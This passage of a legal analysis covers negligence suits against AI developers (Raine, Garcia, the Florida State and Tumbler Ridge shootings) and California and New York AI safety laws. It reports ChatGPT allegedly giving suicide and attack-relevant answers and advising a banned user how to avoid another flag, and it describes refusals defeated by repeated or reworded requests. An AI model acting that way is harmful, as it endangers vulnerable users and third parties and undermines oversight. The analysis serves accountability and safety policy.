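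The jury would compare Adam's conduct with what a reasonably careful 16-year-old of his intelligence, knowledge and experience would have done. Children are held to the adult standard when they do something normally reserved for adults, such as driving, but talking to a chatbot that OpenAI offers to teenagers is unlikely to count as such an activity.

Some courts would not reduce the damages for the suicide. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let a hospital blame a suicidal patient for jumping from a window, because the hospital had a duty to protect her from harming herself. This reasoning fits OpenAI less well, since ChatGPT is not a hospital and had not taken custody of anyone. But it gets stronger the more OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a safe place for people in distress.

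Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, people who knowingly accept a danger cannot sue when it harms them. In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), which arose from a game of touch football, the California Supreme Court held that the doctrine is a complete defense only when the risk is inherent in the activity. Otherwise, accepting a risk counts toward the plaintiff's share of the fault. Rough contact is hard to remove from football without spoiling the game, but a homework tool would be just as useful if it never advised anyone on suicide. Adam may have understood that the information was dangerous. He is much less likely to have understood that months of conversation could deepen his crisis, the danger his family says OpenAI never disclosed.

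After the suit began, OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts when a teenager may be in distress. Like Rule 407, California law bars using such changes to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that the bar does not apply to strict product liability. So if ChatGPT is a product, the jury could hear evidence of the controls for the strict liability claims.

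### Why an average failure rate misleads

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. It wrote that in a long conversation "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have blocked.

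The family argues in its complaint that OpenAI ran the wrong kind of test, checking GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts before its release. They infer this from the company's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which also gave results for GPT-4o. GPT-4o passed every test that used a single prompt asking for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% of the tests that ran over several turns. The inference is plausible, but it is unproven because a document from 2025 doesn't list everything OpenAI did in 2024.

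Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) reports how often Claude responded appropriately to single messages showing a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and to longer simulated conversations on the subject.

| Model | Single messages | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |

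The two companies used different tests, so the table doesn't show which model was safer. The longer tests may also have used harder scenarios, so length may explain only part of each drop. Still, a buyer who saw only the middle column would think the two Claude models were almost equally safe, even though the older one failed about three times as often in the longer conversations.

Anthropic also had Claude continue real conversations in which an older version had written the earlier replies. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 70% of these cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%. This test is probably closer to what the Raines allege, because a model tends to continue in the manner of the conversation so far.

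OpenAI reported better results in October 2025, estimating that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had picked as likely to go wrong. OpenAI wrote and graded that test itself. Progress across the industry has also been uneven, as Claude Fable 5's weaker results on suicide showed.

An independent study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide also did not test back-and-forth conversations, although many young people use chatbots that way. Fortune (2025) covered the study on the day the Raines sued.

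An average also doesn't show who receives the bad answers. Suppose 10,000 people each send a chatbot one message about suicide, and ten people in a prolonged crisis each send 300.

| | Occasional users | Users in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10 |
| Messages about suicide | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Dangerous answers per message | 0.1% | 5% |
| Dangerous answers in total | 10 | 150 |
| Dangerous answers per person | 0.001 | 15 |

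Ten people get 94% of the dangerous answers, and they are the people most likely to act on them. The average failure rate is still 1.2%, which might look respectable in a system card. Even if the safeguards never weakened, someone who sends hundreds of messages has far more chances to get a dangerous answer than someone who sends one.

For a case like *Raine*, a more useful figure would be the share of vulnerable users who receive at least one dangerous answer over several months. A developer could estimate it by simulating long conversations or by reviewing real ones with suitable privacy protections. The developer could also lower that share without making the model better at refusing, by detecting a pattern of warning signs and bringing in a person after the tenth sign instead of the three-hundredth.

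Staff running such a system could not read every conversation that shows signs of suicidal intent. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A mistaken call to a parent or the police could also do serious harm. As in *Patco*, the realistic precaution is to review the highest-scoring accounts, and an account with 23 messages flagged at over 90% confidence would presumably be among them.

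### Garcia and the state of the California cases

A negligence claim of this kind had already survived its first challenge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including negligence. She accepted that, on the facts alleged, the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and could control that risk. She also kept Google and the app's two founders in the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing Garcia, considers this important for future suits against founders.

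At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether Character.AI had been careless. No court will now decide that question in the case, because the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Conway's ruling applied Florida law and does not bind the San Francisco court. A closer precedent from California is the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), which allowed young users' negligence claims against social media companies to proceed but rejected their product liability claims.

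The Raines opposed joining their suit to the others against OpenAI. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) overrode their objection in February 2026 and paused all twelve cases, including any arguments over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a judge took charge of the group. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, as reported in MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

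The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

State governments may get a ruling first. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that nine state courts now have similar claims before them, because Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on October 14. Some of those eight states point out that OpenAI's safeguards are easy to get around, but their main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. Proving that claim would show that OpenAI had misled the public, but a company can be negligent even if it describes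 its weak safeguards honestly.

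## The Florida State and Tumbler Ridge suits and harm to third parties

OpenAI also faces two groups of suits over mass shootings by people who had used ChatGPT. It argues that it owed the victims no duty of care. That defense is stronger here than in *Raine*, since the law rarely requires a company to protect strangers from a customer's crime. But OpenAI can't blame these victims for breaking its terms of use, as it blamed Adam Raine, because they had no part in the conversations.

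### What the plaintiffs allege

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men at Florida State University. The authorities charged a student, Phoenix Ikner. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the victims, sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court in May 2026 (*Joshi v. OpenAI*). A survivor filed a second federal suit in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

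Joshi alleges that Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT over several months. He told it he was lonely and depressed, and asked about extremist politics and past school shootings. According to her complaint, ChatGPT identified guns in photographs he uploaded, explained how they worked and told him when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at his university. ChatGPT answered and allegedly did not pass the conversation to a person for review.

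The conversations Joshi describes consist of plain questions and direct answers, not jailbreaks, although she lists jailbreak detection among the safeguards a developer can build. Many of the questions were harmless on their own. For example, anyone hoping to avoid a lunch queue might ask when the student union is busy. A benchmark that scored each answer separately might therefore find few failures or none. Joshi alleges that nothing in OpenAI's system connected the warning signs.

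The other suits concern a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI's safety system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for conversations about gun violence, and the company banned it in June 2025 without telling the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. The first suits followed in April. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims, and there were 41 suits by November. The plaintiffs now include the provincial government and the school district.

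The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs mainly claim that OpenAI should have warned the police. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports their allegation that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for a referral. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

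Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account, which defeated a safeguard but took none of the skill that "jailbreak" suggests. The evidence of actual jailbreaks became public months after the first suits, in a September report by the magazine *Mother Jones*, which Vennavally-Rao (2026) summarizes in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. ChatGPT reportedly explained to Van Rootselaar why OpenAI had flagged the first account and advised her on how to avoid another flag. It sometimes refused her requests, but she got past the refusals by repeating the requests or changing them slightly.

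| Alleged failure | Florida State (*Joshi*) | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| The user got around refusals | No | Yes, according to *Mother Jones* |
| ChatGPT gave answers it should have withheld | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI missed the warning signs | Yes | Not on the first account; unknown on the second |
| A banned user came back | No | Yes |
| OpenAI did not alert anyone who could have intervened | Yes | Yes |

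A lower jailbreak rate would help only with the first row and perhaps part of the second.

### When a company must protect strangers

Someone who overhears a stranger planning a robbery generally has no legal duty to call the police. American courts make two main exceptions. A person whose own conduct creates a risk must take reasonable care, even if someone else directly causes the harm. A person may also have a duty because of a special relationship with the victim, as a school has with its pupils, or with the dangerous person, as a prison has with its inmates.

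Much of the argument in these suits is therefore about how to describe what OpenAI did. OpenAI resembles the person who overheard the robbers if it merely failed to report a customer, but it resembles a company that created a risk if it supplied a system that helped plan an attack. The plaintiffs allege both, and a judge could accept the second description and reject the first.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* gives the plaintiffs some support in its volume on physical and emotional harm. Under section 19, a defendant's conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, another person's misconduct. Comment h to that section discusses why judges nevertheless screen such claims as a question of duty before a jury considers reasonable care. One practical reason for screening is that almost every serious crime involves something that somebody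 sold, rented or taught to the criminal, and after a massacre it is easy to believe that the seller should have foreseen it. Another is that the criminal usually has no money, which gives the victims' lawyers a strong reason to look for a defendant that does.

Ramakrishnan regards the duty to guard against misuse of AI as unsettled but not absent. That seems right, since no rule exempts software companies from the general obligation not to create unreasonable risks. But no appeals court appears to have decided how far that obligation extends when a chatbot's user attacks somebody else, and judges have often limited it for other businesses. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), for example, New York's highest court held that gun makers owed shooting victims no duty to market guns more carefully, partly because the link between the makers and any particular shooting was remote.

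A seller who knows something about the particular buyer is in a much worse legal position. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a store could be liable for selling a rifle to a visibly drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. The store's record with other customers was irrelevant. Florida courts also recognize a duty when a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, which is close to the reasoning that allowed the negligence claim in *Garcia* to proceed. Joshi can use both arguments, but *Kitchen* helps her more if she can show that somebody at OpenAI had noticed Ikner, or at least that its software had flagged him.

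California's rule is stricter. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state's supreme court held that a defendant who did not create the danger has no duty to protect a victim from a third party unless it has a special relationship with either of them. Courts can narrow that duty for policy reasons but can't use those reasons to create one.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the Tumbler Ridge school, says there was such a relationship. He relies on a California rule from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that psychotherapists must use reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. In that case, a student told his therapist he planned to kill a young woman and later killed her. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

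The lack of a license doesn't fully rebut his argument, because the court in *Tarasoff* based the duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient. But the comparison has other weaknesses. A therapist sees a few dozen patients, is trained to assess them and has agreed to treat them. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and mostly knows them through software. A California statute also limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar never named the school or anyone in it, even a therapist might have escaped liability.

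The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it set up a team to review dangerous accounts. Courts sometimes hold people to a protective task they volunteered for, usually when they made the danger worse or someone relied on them. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI was watching the account, so reliance would be hard to show. If courts accepted a broad version of this argument, companies would also have a reason to stop reviewing accounts.

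### OpenAI's motions and the First Amendment

In September 2026 OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the California federal court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company cited the location of the witnesses and records, and the province's interest in its own policing, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools. The individual plaintiffs answered in November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California. They also said that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little compensation.

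In September, OpenAI argued the merits of the Florida case, saying it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no obligation to give a warning that could have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. On November 18, it asked the California court to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits on similar grounds. Ignorance of the attacker's plans is a more natural defense in Florida, because in the Tumbler Ridge cases OpenAI knew enough to ban the account. There it has to argue that what it knew did not oblige it to act.

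OpenAI also argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. Joshi replied in October that the company could not use free speech to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Some precedents favor OpenAI, as American courts have usually rejected attempts to blame violence on entertainment. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls shot dead at a Kentucky school sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that the 14-year-old killer had used. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the companies, mainly because his reaction was too unusual for them to foresee, but also out of concern for protected speech.

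But the companies in *James* had never heard of the boy, and they sent the same material to everyone. ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, often after that person has told it a lot about himself. Courts have also allowed some suits over words that led to physical harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had teenagers racing each other to find a disc jockey. Two of the teenagers forced another driver off the road and killed him. The court rejected the station's argument that its broadcasts were protected speech.

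A later case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), is closer on its facts. The Fourth Circuit let families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The ruling helps the plaintiffs suing OpenAI less than it might seem, because the publisher had conceded for the purposes of that ruling that it intended to help criminals, and nobody seriously suggests that OpenAI wanted to help a school shooter.

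In *Garcia*, Judge Conway declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Even if ChatGPT's answers are speech, OpenAI is better protected against some of the claims than others. A judge would have good reason to worry about a verdict that punished OpenAI for saying when a university building is busy. It is much harder to describe the decision not to call the police, or the failure to keep a banned user out, as protected expression.

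### Section 230 and the rulings so far

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protects a social media company from most suits over its users' posts. It fits a chatbot badly because the user provides the question, but the company's own model produces the answer. OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defense in *Raine*. No court appears to have ruled on it in the Florida State or Tumbler Ridge suits, and press accounts of OpenAI's motions there focus on other defenses.

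Section 230 might not bar the failure-to-warn claims even if it covered ChatGPT's answers. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a modeling website knew two men were using it to find women to drug and rape, and had warned nobody. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the California federal court, held that Section 230 did not bar her claim because a warning would not have required the site to remove or edit anything its users had posted. The court did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn her, so the decision helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs with Section 230 but not with the larger obstacle of establishing a duty to warn.

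As of December 5, 2026, neither group of suits appears to have had a ruling on dismissal. The latest decision came on December 3, when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge suits, refused OpenAI's request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chat logs sealed, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered that they be released on December 8, except for narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal law protecting stored communications applied to ChatGPT.

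Corley described ChatGPT's responses to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue in these cases", though she did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI would presumably prefer to argue only about whether it had to call the police, because the old rule about strangers helps it most there.

### Would the shootings have happened anyway?

For each alleged failure, the jury would have to ask what would have happened without it. For ChatGPT's answers, that means asking what Ikner would have done if ChatGPT had refused. Joshi can point out that the attack took place around midday, within the period ChatGPT had allegedly named as busiest. But a student would probably already know that a student union is busy at lunchtime. Her claim that months of sympathetic conversation encouraged Ikner to act may be stronger, but it depends on his state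 of mind, which chat logs can only partly reveal.

On the claim that OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar, the jury would have to judge what the police would have done with a report in the eight months between the ban and the shooting. They might have searched the house for guns, or spoken to her once and closed the file. Evidence of how Canadian police handled similar reports would help. OpenAI has also listed the British Columbian institutions involved, and may argue that others had a better chance to prevent the attack.

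If a better ban had kept her off ChatGPT, she might also have gone to a different chatbot. If its safeguards were equally weak, the ban might have changed nothing. The plaintiffs don't have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause or the main one. They need only persuade the jury that the harm probably would not have happened without it.

OpenAI can also argue that the shooter's crime broke the chain of causation. Courts once accepted this argument readily because they held the criminal alone responsible for a deliberate crime. Under the modern rule, the crime does not break the chain if it was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, if a locksmith gives a stranger the key to someone's house, a burglary that follows does not relieve the locksmith of liability, because the danger of burglary is the reason for keeping keys safe. The locksmith would not be liable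 if the stranger dropped the key on somebody's foot, because that risk is not what made handing over the key careless.

Under this rule, a shooting is unlikely to break the chain of causation if the developer had a duty to prevent its model from helping with shootings and was careless about it. OpenAI plainly foresaw this danger, since its terms prohibit violent use and its safety system looked for conversations about gun violence. The plaintiffs' main difficulties are establishing that OpenAI owed a duty and proving that the harm would not have happened if it had taken reasonable care.

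If they got past both, the shooter's share of the blame could still affect the damages. California divides fault by percentage even when one party is a deliberate attacker, which could greatly reduce OpenAI's share of the non-economic losses. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court refused to let Wal-Mart shift fault to a gunman who had shot a customer in its parking lot. Florida changed that rule in 2023 for commercial property owners, but the change doesn't obviously cover a software company. The same carelessness could therefore cost OpenAI much more in Florida than in California.

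### Should only a sophisticated jailbreak relieve the developer?

A simple rule with some appeal would hold the developer responsible unless the criminal used a sophisticated jailbreak. If Van Rootselaar got past refusals by asking again, OpenAI can hardly claim this was unforeseeable. An attack that takes an expert several days is much weaker evidence of carelessness, and few would-be murderers could manage it.

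The rule would still be too harsh on developers in some cases. Ikner allegedly used no jailbreak, but a careful company might still have answered some of his questions. Safeguards that blocked questions about gun safety catches and busy buildings would frustrate many hunters, students and event organizers. If a single innocent-looking answer contributed to a crime, and nothing else in the user's account suggested danger, the developer probably took reasonable care even though the user didn't jailbreak the model.

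It would also be too lenient in other cases. Suppose a specialist spends a week developing a universal jailbreak and reports it to the developer, which does nothing for three months. A killer then copies it from a forum. Although the jailbreak is sophisticated, the developer's failure to fix it is ordinary carelessness. If a company reinstates a user its own staff consider dangerous, the skill of that user's next jailbreak has little bearing on whether the company should have reinstated them.

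Sophistication is better treated as evidence about what the developer could have foreseen and what better safeguards would have cost. A jury can weigh it with the other evidence.

### What the company knew about one user

Evidence that a developer's safeguards stop 99.99% of harmful requests would be relevant to whether the company designed its model carefully. It would not rebut a claim that two employees read one user's messages, believed she might kill people and could not persuade the company to call the police. Ocean Bank was in a similar position in *Patco* when it failed to act on its own risk scores, although in that case nobody had read the warning.

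Weighing cost against risk gives the same result. Suppose an attack causes $50 million of harm and reporting planned attacks to the police would prevent one in five.

| | Accounts that software flags | Accounts that reviewers want to report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user will attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected harm prevented by each report | $100 | $100,000 |

If each report costs $5,000 in staff time, police time and distress to people who would never have hurt anyone, reporting every flagged account would be wasteful. It would still be careless to ignore the reviewers, even though they are wrong about 99 people out of 100. This calculation does not use the jailbreak rate.

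The numbers are invented, and a wrong report could do much more harm than they assume. An armed police visit to a distressed person can end in a death, and people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it reports them. A threshold for referrals is therefore reasonable in principle, and the dispute is over where OpenAI set it. OpenAI has since said that under its new rules it would report the first Van Rootselaar account if it discovered the account today. Like other precautions taken after an injury, that change may not be admissible to prove carelessness, but the plaintiffs can still use what the reviewers allegedly said at the time.

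Other suits raise the same issue, including the stalking case in which a judge kept the user's account blocked. The woman in that case alleges that OpenAI had earlier deactivated the account after flagging the user for activity involving mass-casualty weapons. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that the company knew he was dangerous and failed to warn the people named in his chats. She may have a stronger argument for a duty than the Tumbler Ridge families, because a person named in the chats is an identifiable victim and OpenAI would have known whom to warn.

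In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over a murder-suicide, noting that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about. According to Daily Journal, he observed that those risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Showing that a company knew some users become suicidal would therefore not prove it knew that one of them might kill someone else.

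Joshi has to rely more on what OpenAI should have known. Unless discovery shows somebody reviewed Ikner's account, she will have to prove that careful monitoring would have picked him out from hundreds of millions of users. Failure rates would then be relevant again, but the useful rate would be the share of dangerous users the monitoring missed. That share would be very hard to measure, because most people who talk about violence never commit any.

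The Tumbler Ridge cases may also depend on monitoring if the claim about the first account fails. OpenAI has not said whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did, the plaintiffs can ask why nobody acted on a second warning about the same person. Otherwise, the parties will argue over how hard it was to recognize a banned user who, according to *Mother Jones*, had told ChatGPT about the ban.

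## California's SB 1047 and later attempts to write the standard into law

In all these suits, judges and juries must decide what a careful developer would have done. A legislature could decide some of that in advance. In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have imposed a duty of reasonable care directly on developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it. The laws California and New York have passed since mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

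### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, at a computing cost of over $100 million. It required developers to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, and other harms of similar gravity.

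The bill's definition of harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The definition in effect required uplift, so a jailbreak that produced only such information did not matter, however often it worked.

The bill set no failure rate. It listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its written safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so the comparison with other developers had much the same weight as industry custom has under *The T.J. Hooper*. The considerations concern the developer's conduct rather than its results. A developer could do well on them even if experts broke its model in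 ten minutes, though the state would presumably argue that such a weak model showed the developer had investigated the risks poorly.

SB 1047 might still have produced jailbreak rates indirectly. The bill required a developer's safety protocol to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check compliance. The easiest way to do that is with a number, such as a maximum attack success rate on a named test or a minimum number of expert hours without a universal jailbreak. Developers also had to record their test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Each year a senior officer had to sign a statement assessing the risk that the protocol would not be enough, which would have been useful evidence for a plaintiff.

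Only the attorney general could sue over a developer's safeguards, though employees could ask a court for an order if a developer silenced or punished them for reporting risks. The state could seek a court order for any violation. If the violation caused injury or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. Injured people kept their existing claims.

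### The arguments and the veto

Supporters could say that the bill added little to developers' existing duties. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier version. In his blog post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarized most of the required safeguards as having a policy, publishing it and following it. The bill's main addition was that it would have let the state act before anyone was hurt. An ordinary negligence suit requires an injury, and after a pandemic the developer could pay for only a tiny part of the damage.

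Critics replied that nobody could know what reasonable care meant for a technology with no agreed safety tests. That is fair, but developers face the same uncertainty under negligence law with or without a new statute. A stronger objection was that the duty extended to copies of open-weight models that other people had modified. Since anyone with modest skill can remove a downloaded model's refusals, a developer might have been unable to release a dangerous model's weights. Whether that counts against the bill depends on how dangerous the model is. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill amid concerns about innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

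Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems could do.

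Newsom's veto message did not criticize the reasonable-care standard or the lack of a number defining it. Its objection that the bill ignored whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting works poorly for jailbreaks. The same general-purpose model that writes wedding speeches may be able to help with a weapon, so the setting its developer intended is a poor guide to what an attacker can get from it. A year later, Newsom signed a law that uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues.

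### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, the governor convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the resulting bill, SB 53, as a narrower measure with a "light-touch approach" focused on transparency. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, judges whether its safeguards are adequate, and uses outsiders to assess them. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The law does not specify how effective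 the safeguards must be. According to another California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar but somewhat stricter. It requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects, allows less time for incident reports and has larger penalties. The legislature first passed a version in June 2025 that prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text repealed that version, so New York's law also lacks a direct duty of care.

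| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty on safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Must report a serious jailbreak that has hurt nobody | Possibly | No | No |
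| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Who can sue over safeguards | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum jailbreak rate | None | None | None |
| Status on December 5, 2026 | Vetoed | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 |

The biggest loss between SB 1047 and the two later laws is probably the reporting of jailbreaks that have hurt nobody. SB 1047's list of reportable incidents included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which might have covered a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Under the later laws, a developer that discovers the same jailbreak does not have to report it until the harm occurs.

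Both laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. The term covers only the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition clearly excludes the deaths at issue in *Raine* and the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge suits. It may also exclude a cyberattack in which a person jailbreaks a model and then directs it step by step.

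New York is preparing to enforce its law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27. A new office in the state's financial regulator opened registration for large developers in November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general set up an enforcement team the same month. A comparable Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

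### How a plaintiff could use these laws

Neither law lets injured people sue under it, but both preserve existing rights and remedies, so a breach can still matter in an ordinary negligence case. The most direct route is negligence per se, a doctrine that treats a defendant who breaks a safety law without an excuse as careless, so the jury does not have to decide what a prudent person would have done. The injury must be of the kind the law was meant to prevent, and the victim must be someone it was meant to protect. In California, a violation creates only a presumption of carelessness, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

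The English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874) shows how strict the first condition is. A shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but their owner lost the case because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading between animals. The parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot would have the same difficulty with SB 53, which is meant to prevent catastrophes.

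A victim of a real catastrophe would have a better argument. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will attack its biology filters for 1,000 hours before each release, but the company stops after 200. That violates SB 53, which requires the developer to comply with its own framework. If somebody then uses a jailbreak to release a pathogen that kills 60 people, their families could argue that the violation was negligence per se. The company would reply that the legislature set no standard of care, because it left the company free to choose any testing period, or none. Courts could accept either argument.

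The families would also have to show that the missing 800 hours of testing would probably have uncovered the jailbreak. If testers needed 500 hours on average to find it, and were equally likely to find it in any hour, the chance would be 1 − e^(−800/500), or about 80%. If they needed 2,000 hours on average, the chance would be 33% and the claim would fail. The outcome could therefore depend on expert-hour measurements like those the UK AI Security Institute publishes. A breach that consisted only of filing a report late or leaving something off a website would rarely have caused an injury.

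Negligence per se would have added little to SB 1047. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, so a plaintiff would have had to prove a lack of it to show a violation.

A developer's compliance with the law is evidence of care but ordinarily does not prove it, since a driver who stays under the speed limit in thick fog can still be careless. Courts give compliance more weight when a regulator has considered the specific question in dispute. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), for example, the California Supreme Court held that an aspirin maker did not have to print warnings in Spanish because federal and state rules required them only in English. SB 53 lets each company decide how strong its safeguards should be, so complying with it proves little about whether a filter was good enough.

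Even where negligence per se is unavailable, the published framework is useful evidence. Companies could once describe a safety policy as an aspiration, but that is much harder when the law requires them to follow it. If a company weakens its framework, both laws require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which gives plaintiffs a dated record of what the company decided and why. Because plaintiffs can use the framework as evidence, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep it vague. New York's requirement of detail should limit this, but neither law requires a company to promise any particular result.

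### Protection in exchange for certification

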